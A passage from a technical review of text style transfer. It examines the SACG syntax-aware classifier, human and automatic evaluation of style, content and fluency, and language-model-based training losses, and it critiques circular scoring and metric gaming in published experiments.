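| Plain encoder and TextCNN | 78.7% | 15.6 | 223 | 89.3% | 49.1 | 230 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference to perplexity, but replacing the classifier as well nearly tripled it on both datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per word, so it is fairer to divide up the change using surprise. On GYAFC, surprise rose by 0.13 when the encoder was replaced and by a further 0.99 when the classifier was replaced too, so the classifier accounts for about 88% of the total. The share on Yelp is the same.

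The second and third versions have the same encoder, so comparing them isolates the classifier's effect. But no version combines the syntax-aware encoder with TextCNN. If a syntax-aware encoder can keep sentences fluent despite a poor classifier, the classifier matters less in the full system than it does in that comparison.

The accuracy figures are the weakest part of the comparison, because the classifier used to train SACG also scored its output. The version trained with TextCNN may have lost five points on GYAFC partly because it was trained with a different classifier from the one that scored it. BLEU and perplexity do not depend on the scoring classifier, and both were worse for the TextCNN version on both datasets. The choice of classifier therefore very likely affected the text, although the paper gives only one result per version and does not report how much results varied across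 repeated runs.

### Comparison with human rewrites

Hu, Lee and Aggarwal compared the sentence structure of the outputs with that of GYAFC's human rewrites. They parsed both into constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases, and calculated the tree edit distance, which counts how many nodes one has to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another. SACG's outputs averaged a distance of 13.2 from the four human rewrites. The best of eleven earlier systems, DualRL, averaged 15.2, and the worst averaged 21.0.

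They concluded that SACG had learned the syntax of formal and informal text. A simpler explanation is that SACG changes less of the sentence. Its outputs had a word overlap of 0.591 with their sources, compared with 0.342 to 0.393 for the human rewrites. An output that keeps most of its source also keeps most of the source's structure, and GYAFC's rewrites often stay close to the source too.

Like BLEU, METEOR measures overlap with human rewrites and rewards copying. In the GYAFC experiments of *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, unchanged informal sentences scored 0.738 on METEOR, while the systems that rewrote them scored between 0.292 and 0.443.

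Hu, Lee and Aggarwal report no tree distance for copied sentences, so it is unclear how much of SACG's advantage comes from changing little of the input. Overlap cannot explain all of it, because the system with the second-highest overlap, 0.509, had a distance of 17.9. They also give no distance between two human rewrites of the same sentence, which would show how close a person would come to SACG's 13.2.

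### Human fluency ratings

Two linguistics researchers rated the outputs of SACG and four earlier systems for 200 GYAFC sentences, without knowing which system had produced which output. They judged style, content and fluency. On the fluency scale, 1 meant too many grammatical errors and 6 meant a perfect sentence. The earlier systems were DualRL, which uses reinforcement learning; PFST, a probabilistic model; DAST, which adapts to a new domain; and Delete-and-Retrieve, which removes style words and looks up replacements. The table sets the ratings beside the automatic measures from the same paper:

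| System | Human fluency rating | Tree edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACG | 5.07 | 13.2 | 73 |
| PFST | 4.54 | 15.5 | 116 |
| DualRL | 4.52 | 15.2 | 266 |
| DAST | 3.68 | 16.6 | 352 |
| Delete-and-Retrieve | 3.23 | 21.0 | 74 |

SACG's lead over PFST is about half a point. Sampling alone would make that gap doubtful only if the difference between the two systems' ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.7 across the 200 sentences, which is implausibly large on a scale where no difference can exceed 5. The raters also agreed well on fluency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But there were only two raters, so the result may partly reflect their own standards.

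The comparison also gives reason to doubt the perplexity figures in the ablation. Delete-and-Retrieve had almost the same perplexity as SACG but the lowest fluency rating, while DualRL had a much higher rating despite a perplexity of 266. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that GPT-2 perplexity correlates only weakly with human judgments of fluency, and that fine-tuning GPT-2 first, as Hu, Lee and Aggarwal did, improves the correlation only slightly. The ablation's rise in perplexity from 83 to 223 therefore does not show how much worse a reader would find the sentences.

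Tree distance follows the fluency ratings much more closely across these five systems. It would have been a useful measure for the ablation, but Hu, Lee and Aggarwal calculated it only for complete systems. The human raters did not see the ablated versions either.

Outputs for one formal sentence, "also, i dislike it when my father is unhappy.", show the kind of difference the raters may have noticed:

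- SACG: "i also hate it when my father is unhappy!!"
- PFST: "so i miss it when my father is 18."
- DAST: "also, i r it when my father is men!"
- DualRL: "also i thrilled"

SACG moved "also", replaced one verb and added exclamation marks, leaving the rest intact. PFST's sentence is grammatical but has a different meaning, so it would score well on fluency and badly on content. The other two sentences are broken. The contrast with DualRL disappears on Yelp, where both systems turned "We will definitely come back here!" into "We will not come back here!"

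### How much of the effect comes from syntax

The ablation changes more than whether the classifier uses a parse, because SACG's classifier has a Bi-LSTM, graph layers and attention, all of which TextCNN lacks. Any of these could have helped the generator.

One possible reason is that SACG's classifier averages over the whole sentence, so it can send feedback to every word. Because of max-pooling, each of TextCNN's filters sends feedback to only a single window of words. Feedback on every word might produce more fluent text even if the matrix contained no useful grammatical links.

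Replacing A with the identity matrix would test this explanation. That matrix has only the self-links, so the graph layers would process each word separately while the Bi-LSTM and attention stayed in place. A second control could replace the parse trees with random ones. If fluency stayed the same, the parse could hardly have caused the improvement. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal ran neither control.

They also left the new classifier out of their shuffle test. A classifier that uses parses would need a more careful test, because shuffling the words and then parsing the result would mix the effect of word order with the parser's errors. Moving the words but keeping their original parse links would show how much the Bi-LSTM's reading order matters. Changing the links in an intact sentence would show how much the parse matters.

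The new classifier shows little sign of being better at recognising formality. It assigned the target style to between 82.1% and 84.6% of the human rewrites, whereas TextCNN correctly classified 88.6% of ordinary GYAFC test sentences. The two sets of sentences differ, so this does not prove that TextCNN is more accurate. A classifier that is less accurate on human text can also guide a generator better if its errors are harder to exploit.

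Two raters found SACG's formality rewrites more fluent than those of four earlier systems. When both classifiers were used with the same plain encoder, SACG's led to text with much lower perplexity than TextCNN did. The experiments do not establish that the classifier learned syntax or that the parse caused the improvement.

### Other models that use a parse

No independent group appears to have repeated the SACG experiments, but two other systems, both of which use a parse in the generator, provide some evidence about whether a parse helps.

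*GTAE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses dependency links to restrict which words can exchange information. Each word receives information only from itself, its neighbours in the parse and an extra node that represents the style. The system gives the rewrite the same links as its source, then uses a small recurrent network to produce the final sentence. A TextCNN classifier scores that sentence.

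Keeping the links fixed works well for sentiment, where "I really like chili" can become "I really dislike chili". It would work less well for formality, since formal rewrites often rearrange the sentence. It also doesn't guarantee natural English. GTAE turned "she was absolutely fantastic and i love what she did!" into "she was absolutely rude and i shame what she did!", which keeps the structure but misuses "shame".

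Shi and colleagues did run the identity-matrix control. Without the parse, style accuracy on Yelp fell from 88.7% to 84.3%, and self-BLEU hardly changed (64.8 in both cases). They measured naturalness with three classifiers trained to distinguish human from machine-generated sentences, and all three scores rose when the parse was gone:

| Naturalness classifier | With parse | Without parse |
|---|---|---|
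| First | 0.618 | 0.751 |
| Second | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Third | 0.664 | 0.719 |

If the parse improved fluency, one would expect the opposite result, but the naturalness scores are doubtful. Another version in *GTAE* copied its input almost exactly, with a self-BLEU of 99.6, and got naturalness scores of 0.674, 0.936 and 0.684. The classifiers therefore rated sentences generated without a parse as more natural than nearly unchanged human ones.

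The drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence that the parse helps than it seems. With the identity matrix, words cannot exchange information inside GTAE's graph modules, so the control removes context as well as syntax. A fairer control would let every word attend to every other word. Accuracy was also unstable, falling from 88.7% to 83.6% when pretraining ran for eight passes over the data instead of ten, a larger drop than removing the parse caused.

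In *Fluency Matters! Controllable Style Transfer with Syntax Guidance*, Han and Sohn (2023) write each sentence's constituency tree as a sequence of symbols and encode it separately from the words. To change the style, they multiply a style vector by a number that sets the strength of the change, then add the result to the encoded words. In two earlier systems with adjustable strength, fluency fell as the setting rose because the systems inserted more opinion words. One turned "the service is friendly and attentive." into "the service is then rude and had old fill that is your worse." Han and Sohn's system turned the same sentence into "the service is slow and rude."

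On Yelp, removing the parse from the system raised perplexity from 40.9 to 45.8 and lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 57.3% and BLEU from 18.8 to 13.7. But the system's word encoder has no position codes and works much like a bag of words, so removing the parse also took away the generator's main source of information about the original word order. A version with position codes and no parse would show whether the grammatical analysis adds anything beyond word order.

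The parse also explains little of the system's advantage in perplexity. An earlier system that Sohn helped develop scored 101.3 on the same data, more than twice the score of Han and Sohn's version without a parse. The version without a parse changed the style less often, which may have made fluency easier to maintain, but other differences between the systems probably matter more than the parse. The full system's BLEU was also well below the earlier system's 33.9. Han and Sohn discuss SACG's findings about classifiers, but they did not run SACG.

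### Pretrained generators

Every generator above learned to write mainly from a style dataset. A pretrained generator already produces well-formed sentences, so giving its classifier a parse might help much less. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a pretrained generator against style classifiers that differ only in whether they use a parse. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, for example, describes no reward based on a parse.

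The closest recent comparison, *Syntax-Guided Diffusion Language Models with User-Integrated Personalization* (2025), generates new text instead of rewriting a source. It uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into text over many steps. The researchers generated 1,000 Yelp reviews per sentiment and compared them with 1,000 human reviews. The models with syntactic guidance generally did better than a diffusion model without it on similarity to the overall distribution of human text, overlap in syntactic patterns, and classifier accuracy. This suggests that explicit syntax can still help a newer kind of generator, but the guidance was in the generator, so the result does not show what a syntax-aware classifier would do.

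With large language models, researchers can also account for syntax without including a parse in the training loss. *SynDec* (2025) has a language model compare example pairs and describe their differences in vocabulary, syntax, tone and meaning, then uses the descriptions to guide new rewrites. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) changes a language model's output probabilities so that its sentences match a chosen structure. Someone must choose that structure first, whereas a style classifier would have to learn which structures are typical of formal writing.

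Another approach could address SACG's difficulty with broken sentences. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate a sentence and its constituency tree together, as a single sequence z:

p(z) = Πₜ p(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

Such a model assigns a probability to the tree as well as to the words, so an unlikely structure could lower a sentence's score. SACG's matrix records only which links the parser chose, not how likely they were.

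## How far a classifier's style score can be trusted

Style accuracy is weak evidence of success when the classifier that scores a generator also guided its training. A generator trained to make text more formal, for example, can game the reward by making changes that raise the classifier's score but that a reader would not call formal.

Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much the evidence weakens. Suppose that half of a generator's rewrites really are formal. At first the classifier approves 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Style accuracy is then 50%, and the probability that an approved rewrite is formal is

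0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

During training, the generator learns to produce informal or broken sentences that score well. The classifier now approves 98% of the formal rewrites and 80% of the rest. Style accuracy has risen to 89%, but if only half of the rewrites are formal, as before, the probability that an approved one is formal has fallen to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) = 55%

An independent judge is a classifier, language model or person that took no part in training the generator. Its scores are better evidence because the generator never learned from them. But an independent judge can still make the same mistakes as the classifier used to train the generator.

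### Judges that share errors

*Style Transfer for Texts* (Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2019) points out that several sentiment-transfer papers evaluated their output with a classifier trained on the same corpus as the generator. If a word predicts the label throughout that corpus, two classifiers trained on the corpus will probably both learn to rely on that word.

Giving the two classifiers different architectures removes only some of the errors they share. A recurrent network, for example, can detect repetition that TextCNN misses. But most accurate classifiers would have learned the same mistake from the wrongly labelled Sudoku grids described earlier. Splitting the data between the two classifiers doesn't help either if both halves contain the misleading cue.

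Test accuracy would not reveal the overlap. If the generator's classifier approved 100 failed rewrites, a judge that wrongly approves 10% of failed texts, with errors unrelated to the classifier's, would approve about ten of them. A judge that had learned the same cues might approve seventy and still have a 10% error rate on ordinary text, because texts that fool it are more common in the generator's output. Researchers could measure the overlap directly by collecting outputs that people reject and counting how many both the judge and the generator's classifier approve.

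A second classifier trained on a different corpus should share fewer errors with the original classifier, although that corpus may define "formal" differently. Human raters can also judge the text, and they were not trained on the original classifier's data.

### Classifier scores against human ratings

Hu, Lee and Aggarwal published style scores from both a classifier and human raters for five systems on GYAFC. The classifier was the one used to train SACG. The raters were two linguistics researchers, who marked whether each output was in the target style and also rated its fluency.

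| System | Target style according to the classifier | Target style according to the raters | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACG | 84.1% | 44.5% | 39.6 |
| DAST | 78.3% | 27.5% | 50.8 |
| DualRL | 59.8% | 28.5% | 31.3 |
| Delete-and-Retrieve | 50.7% | 25.5% | 25.2 |
| PFST | 48.3% | 24.0% | 24.3 |

The classifier and the raters rank the systems almost identically. Only DAST and DualRL change places, so nine of the ten pairs are in the same order. But the gaps between systems differ in size. DAST leads PFST by 30 points on the classifier's scores and by 3.5 points on the raters'.

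The classifier scored the whole test set and the raters saw only a sample, but sampling error is too small to explain this. If the outputs vary independently, the difference between two shares of about 25%, with 200 sentences per system, has a standard error of roughly 4.4 points. The raters' gap of 3.5 points is therefore compatible with no difference between the systems, but hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about 12 points.

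The raters' agreement on style was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The raters accepted 30% of the outputs on average. If each accepted about that share, p_e is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and a kappa of 0.54 corresponds to agreement on 81% of the outputs. They disagreed on about one output in five, so DualRL's one-point lead over DAST is too small to be meaningful. Random disagreement would not hide a 30-point gap, though, because to do so it would have to favour PFST consistently.

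The raters put SACG 16 points ahead of DualRL, a gap of more than three standard errors, so its first place does not depend on the circular scoring. But the classifier's scores may overstate how close SACG came to solving the task. They put SACG level with the human rewrites, while the raters accepted fewer than half of its outputs. The raters did not rate the human rewrites, so it is unclear how strict they were. If they would have accepted only half of those too, SACG was close to human level.

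The classifier's score differs more from the raters' score for DAST than for SACG, although only SACG had trained against this classifier. This suggests that circular scoring is not the main problem. Errors shared between classifiers could explain DAST's larger difference. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal list DAST and DualRL among the systems that use style classifiers, but not Delete-and-Retrieve or PFST. The three systems that use a classifier (SACG, DAST and DualRL) have the three largest differences. But the raters gave the four earlier systems nearly equal scores, so for those four the difference depends mostly on the classifier's score, and five systems are too few to settle the cause.

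The raters may also have been unwilling to call a broken sentence formal or informal, whatever words it used. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between people's ratings of style and of fluency in one formality dataset. DAST's outputs were much less fluent than PFST's, so the raters could have given DAST less credit for style than the classifier did. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the raters judged Delete-and-Retrieve's style about as successful as PFST's even though it had the lowest fluency rating.

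### Earlier judges and unstable scores

Style accuracy was at first the only automatic measure. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, recounts that researchers added measures of content and fluency once they realised that high accuracy guaranteed neither. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, surveyed 23 papers and found that 14 used a one-layer convolutional network like Kim's to score style. Only 10 of the 23 measured fluency, nine of them by perplexity.

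Krishna and colleagues replaced the convolutional classifier with RoBERTa-large. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.8% on formality test sentences, and from 83.5% to 90.4% on sentences from Shakespeare's plays and their modern versions. People wrote all of these sentences, so the results don't establish that RoBERTa-large is better at rejecting a generator's broken output.

A system's style score can depend heavily on which classifier judges it. Krishna and colleagues also tested PFST, which they call DLSM, on formality data from GYAFC. Their classifier assigned 78.0% of PFST's outputs to the target style, while Hu, Lee and Aggarwal's classifier assigned 48.3%. The training runs and test sentences may also have differed, so the choice of classifier may not explain the whole 30-point gap. Either way, a style accuracy from one paper is a poor guide to how a system would compare with those in another.

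The same classifier can also give one model very different scores. Tikhonov and colleagues trained several sentiment-transfer models from scratch five times each. Between runs of the same model, accuracy varied by up to 5 points and BLEU by up to 8. These differences are large enough to reverse many published rankings and about as large as the drop in SACG's accuracy in its ablation. Pang reports that one model had 79% accuracy and a BLEU of 7.6 at one stopping point in training, and 53% and 11.2 at another. A researcher who reports a single figure has therefore also chosen a point on the trade-off between style and content, perhaps unintentionally.

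Tikhonov and colleagues then raised a system's score without improving its texts. They ran a style classifier on each batch of outputs and replaced every rejected sentence with a copy of an accepted one from the same batch, choosing the one with the highest BLEU against the input. Wherever the system had failed, a user would therefore have received a rewrite of a different input. Reported accuracy nevertheless rose to 100%, BLEU against the inputs stayed within the usual variation between training runs, and BLEU against the human rewrites increased.

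### Scoring each sentence on all three measures

That trick works because researchers average style, content and fluency separately over the test set, and separate averages do not show whether the successes fall on the same sentences. Suppose a system has to make "Gotta see both sides of the story." formal, and produces these four outputs in four attempts. A 1 means that the output passes:

| Output | Style | Content | Fluency | Product |
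|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have to consider both sides of the story. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gotta see both sides of the story. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I would appreciate your assistance. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| story both have of You sides the to consider | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The system averages 75% on every measure, but only one output in four is usable. Another system with the same averages could produce three usable outputs and one that fails every test. If the averages are a, b and c, the share of outputs that pass all three tests can lie anywhere between max(0, a + b + c − 2) and the smallest average. Here that range is 0.25 to 0.75.

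Krishna and colleagues multiply the three scores for each sentence and only then take the average over the test set X:

J = (1/|X|) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

ACC is 1 if the classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 otherwise. SIM is a similarity score computed from word-piece vectors. FL is 1 if a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA labels the output grammatically acceptable. Since such classifiers label nearly all shuffled sentences unacceptable, a scrambled output would usually get an FL of 0, and therefore a J of 0, even if its ACC were 1.

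One survey of style-transfer papers found only three that combined the measures sentence by sentence. To show what the other papers' evaluations could miss, the researchers built a baseline that does no style transfer. On the formality data, it copies its input 40% of the time and otherwise returns a random sentence from the target-style corpus.

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Geometric mean of the averages | J |
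|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or retrieve at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT, an unsupervised translation system | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| PFST (DLSM) | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |

The baseline is marginally the best of the three by the geometric mean but clearly the worst by J, because a copied sentence fails on style and a random one fails on content.

The geometric mean misses this because it uses only the three averages, which don't show how often a system succeeds on all three measures at once. For UNMT, the product of the averages is 0.785 × 0.491 × 0.525 = 20.2%, almost exactly its J, as one would expect if its failures on the three measures were unrelated. The baseline's product is nearly the same, 20.4%, but its J is only 7.3 because it rarely succeeds on style and content in the same sentence.

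An overall score for the test set also depends on how it combines the measures. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal rank systems by a geometric mean that includes the inverse of perplexity, so halving the perplexity raises the score as much as doubling the accuracy. As a result, DeleteOnly, a simple system that reached the target style for 18.7% of GYAFC sentences, scores higher (1.11) than DAST (1.01), which reached it for 78.3%.

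Krishna and colleagues also had people judge the content and grammar of 150 outputs per system, while the classifier still scored style. For UNMT, 14.7% of outputs passed on style and content, and 7.3% also passed on grammar. For PFST, the shares were 15.3% and 10.0%. Roughly half of UNMT's otherwise successful outputs, and a third of PFST's, were ungrammatical. The researchers' own system, STRAP, fine-tunes GPT-2 on automatically generated paraphrases and does not train against a style classifier. It lost about a quarter of its otherwise successful outputs to the grammar test, dropping from 54.7% to 41.3%.

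J inherits the errors of its components. If the style classifier approves a fluent, faithful sentence in the wrong style, the sentence counts as a success under J. J can also reject good text, since the grammar classifier accepted only 79% of the genuine reference sentences in the Shakespeare data. Researchers need to report the three components alongside J, because J alone does not show which one failed.

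### Why agreement with people can mislead

Researchers usually check a classifier's style scores by correlating them with human ratings, where a Pearson correlation of 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) did this for three systems on Yelp, with three people rating each of 244 texts per system. Style scores from TextCNN correlated with the ratings at 0.54, and those from fastText at 0.52. Basic fastText only averages word vectors, so a classifier can reach ordinary levels of agreement with people on sentiment without using word order.

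*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, a larger 2025 study by Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, gives similar figures for a pretrained classifier. It compared automatic measures with human ratings on sentiment transfer and on detoxification, the removal of offensive language. For English, style accuracy correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on sentiment and 0.36 on detoxification. Correlations for Hindi and Bengali sentiment were slightly higher, at 0.61 and 0.57. The paper describes these correlations as moderate to good. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.51² = 0.26).

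Pauli and colleagues showed how much such figures depend on the texts in the comparison. They studied measures of content. Existing datasets contain the outputs of particular systems, so they built another with 500 samples, in which each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a lot and keeps the content. The other stays close to the original wording but contains a factual error. For example, they took the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President." and had to make it more positive. The faithful version has the presidents strengthening "important ties over lunch", and in the faulty one China's president enjoys lunch with "the Brazilian first lady". These are the correlations with human ratings of content:

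| Measure | Outputs of existing systems | Human-written rewrites | Purpose-built test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the source | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore, which compares BERT's word vectors | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted to rate content | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

BERTScore was the best measure on system outputs and nearly useless on the new test set. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the outputs of existing systems happen to stay close to the source when the systems succeed and drift away from it when they fail. Similarity to the source would then predict whether content was preserved without measuring it. The new test set deliberately breaks that link, so it exaggerates how often the measures would fail in normal use, but it shows what their scores depend on.

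The two studies are compatible. Mukherjee and colleagues tested style measures on outputs from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned versions of BART, a pretrained generator. Most text from such models is grammatical, and people usually agree that a grammatical sentence has the target style if it contains that style's vocabulary. A classifier that ignored sentence structure could therefore do well in that comparison and still fail on scrambled text.

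Suppose people accept the style of 60 out of 100 fluent outputs. A classifier that ignores word order approves 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40, so its approvals have a correlation of 0.58 with human judgments. If a scrambled copy of every output is added to the test, people reject all 100 copies, but the classifier approves 60 of them, as many as before. The correlation falls to 0.31 although the classifier has not changed. Reinforcement learning can shift a generator toward scrambled outputs like these, so a correlation measured on other systems' outputs may not hold for a generator trained against the classifier.

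### Language models as style judges

A language model can judge style from a written instruction, without training on a style dataset. It therefore avoids the cues of that particular dataset, although the generator's developers can still make the scoring circular by using the same judge as a reward. Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to rate outputs on a graded scale. The correlations with people were:

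| Judge and question | English sentiment | English detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, style | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, style | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, style | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, fluency | 0.43 | 0.16 |

GPT-4 agreed with people on style far more than the classifier did, and Llama agreed far less. Llama's correlation with people's judgments of sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.49 when it had to give a yes-or-no answer instead of a graded one. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

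Results for formality are weaker. In Pauli and colleagues' comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.57 on the strength of a formality change, 0.46 on sentiment, and only 0.25 on rewrites meant to make arguments more appropriate. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. According to *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), human annotators agree less about style than about content.

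That study also found that styles are harder to tell apart in text from language models. On such text, performance fell by 11.3% for language-model judges, 26.7% for measures based on word sequences, and 38.3% for vectors trained to represent style. One prompting strategy raised the language-model judges' accuracy by about 25%, but others made no significant difference.

Some of the highest figures for language-model judges come from averages. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.858 between a language model's style scores and people's, after averaging the scores for each of five models and four styles. Averaging cancels errors on individual texts. If a judge's errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in an average of 100 texts would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Such a judge can rank systems well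 and still be a poor reward for training, where the generator gets a score for each text. The researchers were also validating their own evaluation method, so an outside check would carry more weight.

None of these figures shows whether a language model would mark down a scrambled sentence. GPT-4's low correlations with human fluency ratings don't establish that it would not, because they come from generators that rarely write broken text. When nearly all sentences are fluent, people's ratings differ mostly in small ways, and a judge that would spot a scrambled sentence can still correlate poorly with them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for detoxification in nine languages, is more encouraging. XCOMET-LITE, a trained quality measure, clearly beat the language models on fluency only in Amharic and Chinese. The paper attributes the language models' results in the other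 languages to their better grasp of grammar and naturalness. Pauli and colleagues left fluency out, and the errors they planted concern content.

They do propose a style measure that should respond to broken order. It uses a language model's probability for each word of the rewrite under three instructions, which are to change the style, to paraphrase and to repeat:

S = (1/n) Σ (p_style − max(p_paraphrase, p_repeat))

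If "consider" has a probability of 0.30 under "make this formal", 0.10 under "paraphrase" and 0.01 under "repeat", it adds 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10) to the sum. In a scrambled sentence, most words should have probabilities close to 0 under all three instructions and add almost nothing, however formal they are. But an unchanged copy would score below 0, because its words are most probable under "repeat", so a scrambled sentence could score higher than a copied one. The measure's formality scores also correlated weakly with human judgments, at 0.19 at best.

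In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), Kang, He and colleagues used a benchmark called *OrderProbe* to test how language models handle scrambled input. They collected 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and presented each in all 23 wrong orders. They asked twelve models to restore the original order and explain the expression's meaning, rather than to judge the scrambled text. They chose fixed expressions because a scrambled sentence often has several valid reconstructions.

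When the models answered directly, the best restored 31% of the expressions. Step-by-step reasoning raised the best result to 62%. People restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. The models often gave a plausible explanation of the meaning even when they got the order wrong. For Korean, where a syllable carries less meaning than a Chinese character, the models restored 5.7% on average, barely more than the 4.3% expected from picking one of the other 23 orders at random.

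These results concern restoring the correct order, which is harder than noticing that the order is wrong. A reader may see at once that "story both have of You sides the to consider" is broken and still need time to repair it. *OrderProbe* contains no full sentences or style ratings, and it does not test whether a model gives bad text a lower score. It is most relevant to style judging because models could often recover meaning from scrambled parts, and a judge that can do this might also recognize scrambled formal words as formal.

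Researchers could test the judge directly with the shuffle test, giving it intact and scrambled versions of the same outputs and asking about style and grammaticality in separate questions. The grammaticality score should fall sharply for the scrambled versions. A high style score would not be an error, since scrambled sentences have no correct style label, but anyone using that score alone would not learn that the sentences were ungrammatical.

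## Training signals that penalise broken sentence structure

A style classifier scores a rewrite as a whole, so a sentence with the right vocabulary can score well even if one word is in the wrong place. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (Yang, Hu et al., 2018) replaced the classifier with a language model trained on real sentences in the target style. The generator's loss was lower when its rewrites were more probable under that language model, so an improbable word raised the loss whether it had the wrong style or broke the sentence.

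### Blame for individual words

A language model computes the probability of a sentence as a product of next-word probabilities. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per word:

−log P(s̃) = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Take "the terrible here is awkward", in which an earlier system had replaced the noun "menudo" with an adjective. With invented probabilities, the terms might be:

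| Word | Probability given the words before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| terrible | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| here | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| is | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| awkward | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The two largest losses are at "terrible" and "here", where the sentence goes wrong. A classifier returns only one number for the whole sentence. Its gradient reaches every word, but it can favour "terrible" in any position.

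The language model's loss also depends on how rare a word is, so it can be high even when the word fits. In the same position, "menudo" might have a probability of 0.0005 and a loss of 7.6, more than the ungrammatical "terrible". A common noun such as "food" would have a lower loss than either. Yang and colleagues observed this effect, which they call over-smoothing. Their system turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my food it was so good."

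The form of the loss may make over-smoothing worse. The generator produces blended words, as in the methods described earlier, and the loss at each position is −Σ p̃ log p̂, where p̃ is the generator's distribution over words and p̂ is the language model's. For a fixed p̂, the generator minimises this loss by putting all its probability on the language model's most likely word. Yang and colleagues write that the loss is lowest when the two distributions match, but if p̂ is 0.7 for one word and 0.3 for another, matching it gives a loss of 0.61, while always choosing the first word gives 0.36. Only the reconstruction loss discourages the generator from always choosing the most likely word.

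Yang and colleagues tested the method on Yelp. In this table, perplexity comes from language models trained on the target sentiment:

| System | Style accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity of negative outputs | Perplexity of positive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional discriminators (Shen et al.) | 79.5% | 12.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Style classifier (Hu, Yang et al.) | 87.7% | 65.6 | 115.6 | 239.8 |
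| Language model | 83.3% | 38.6 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Language model and classifier | 91.2% | 57.8 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| Real sentences | – | – | 35.8 | 38.8 |

Compared with the classifier-based system, the language model cut perplexity by about three-quarters for negative outputs and more than four-fifths for positive ones. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and the outputs kept much less of the source. Using both signals gave the highest accuracy and recovered most of the overlap with the source, while perplexity stayed far below the classifier-based system's. Adding the classifier to the language model also raised BLEU from 13.4 to 22.3, measured against human rewrites of 500 sentences. The classifier probably helped because it changes little besides the opinion words.

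The perplexity figures are biased towards the new method, because the study used the same kind of language model to train the generator and to score its output. Measuring style with the training classifier creates the same problem. Yang and colleagues used only automatic measures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a reader would notice. The negative outputs were more predictable than real negative reviews (perplexity 30.3 against 35.8), which is consistent with over-smoothing.

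### The advantage of short sentences

Early experiments also produced sentences that were too short. Every word adds a positive loss, so leaving words out usually lowers the total. For example, ten words with an average loss of 3 total 30, while five worse words with an average loss of 4 total 20.

Yang and colleagues divided the loss by the sentence's length and forced each rewrite to have the same number of words as its source. Together, these changes stabilised training and prevented the overly short outputs.

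Dividing the loss by length alone could have encouraged repetition. Suppose the generator writes the ten-word sentence twice, and each word in the second copy has a loss of only 0.5 because the language model can predict it from the first. The average then falls from 3 to 1.75. A fixed length prevents the generator from adding the second copy, but it also rules out many good rewrites. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story." has seven words, while its formal version, "You have to consider both sides of the story.", has nine. The restriction matters less for changing sentiment, where replacing one word is often enough.

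### Style, meaning and grammar in one reward

Recent systems usually keep the style classifier and add other scores to it. STAMP, the system in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, multiplies three of them:

R = TSS^α · MS^β · F^γ

TSS is the probability that the style classifier assigns to the target style. MS is the cosine similarity between vectors for the source and the rewrite. F is the probability that a classifier trained on CoLA assigns to the label "grammatical".

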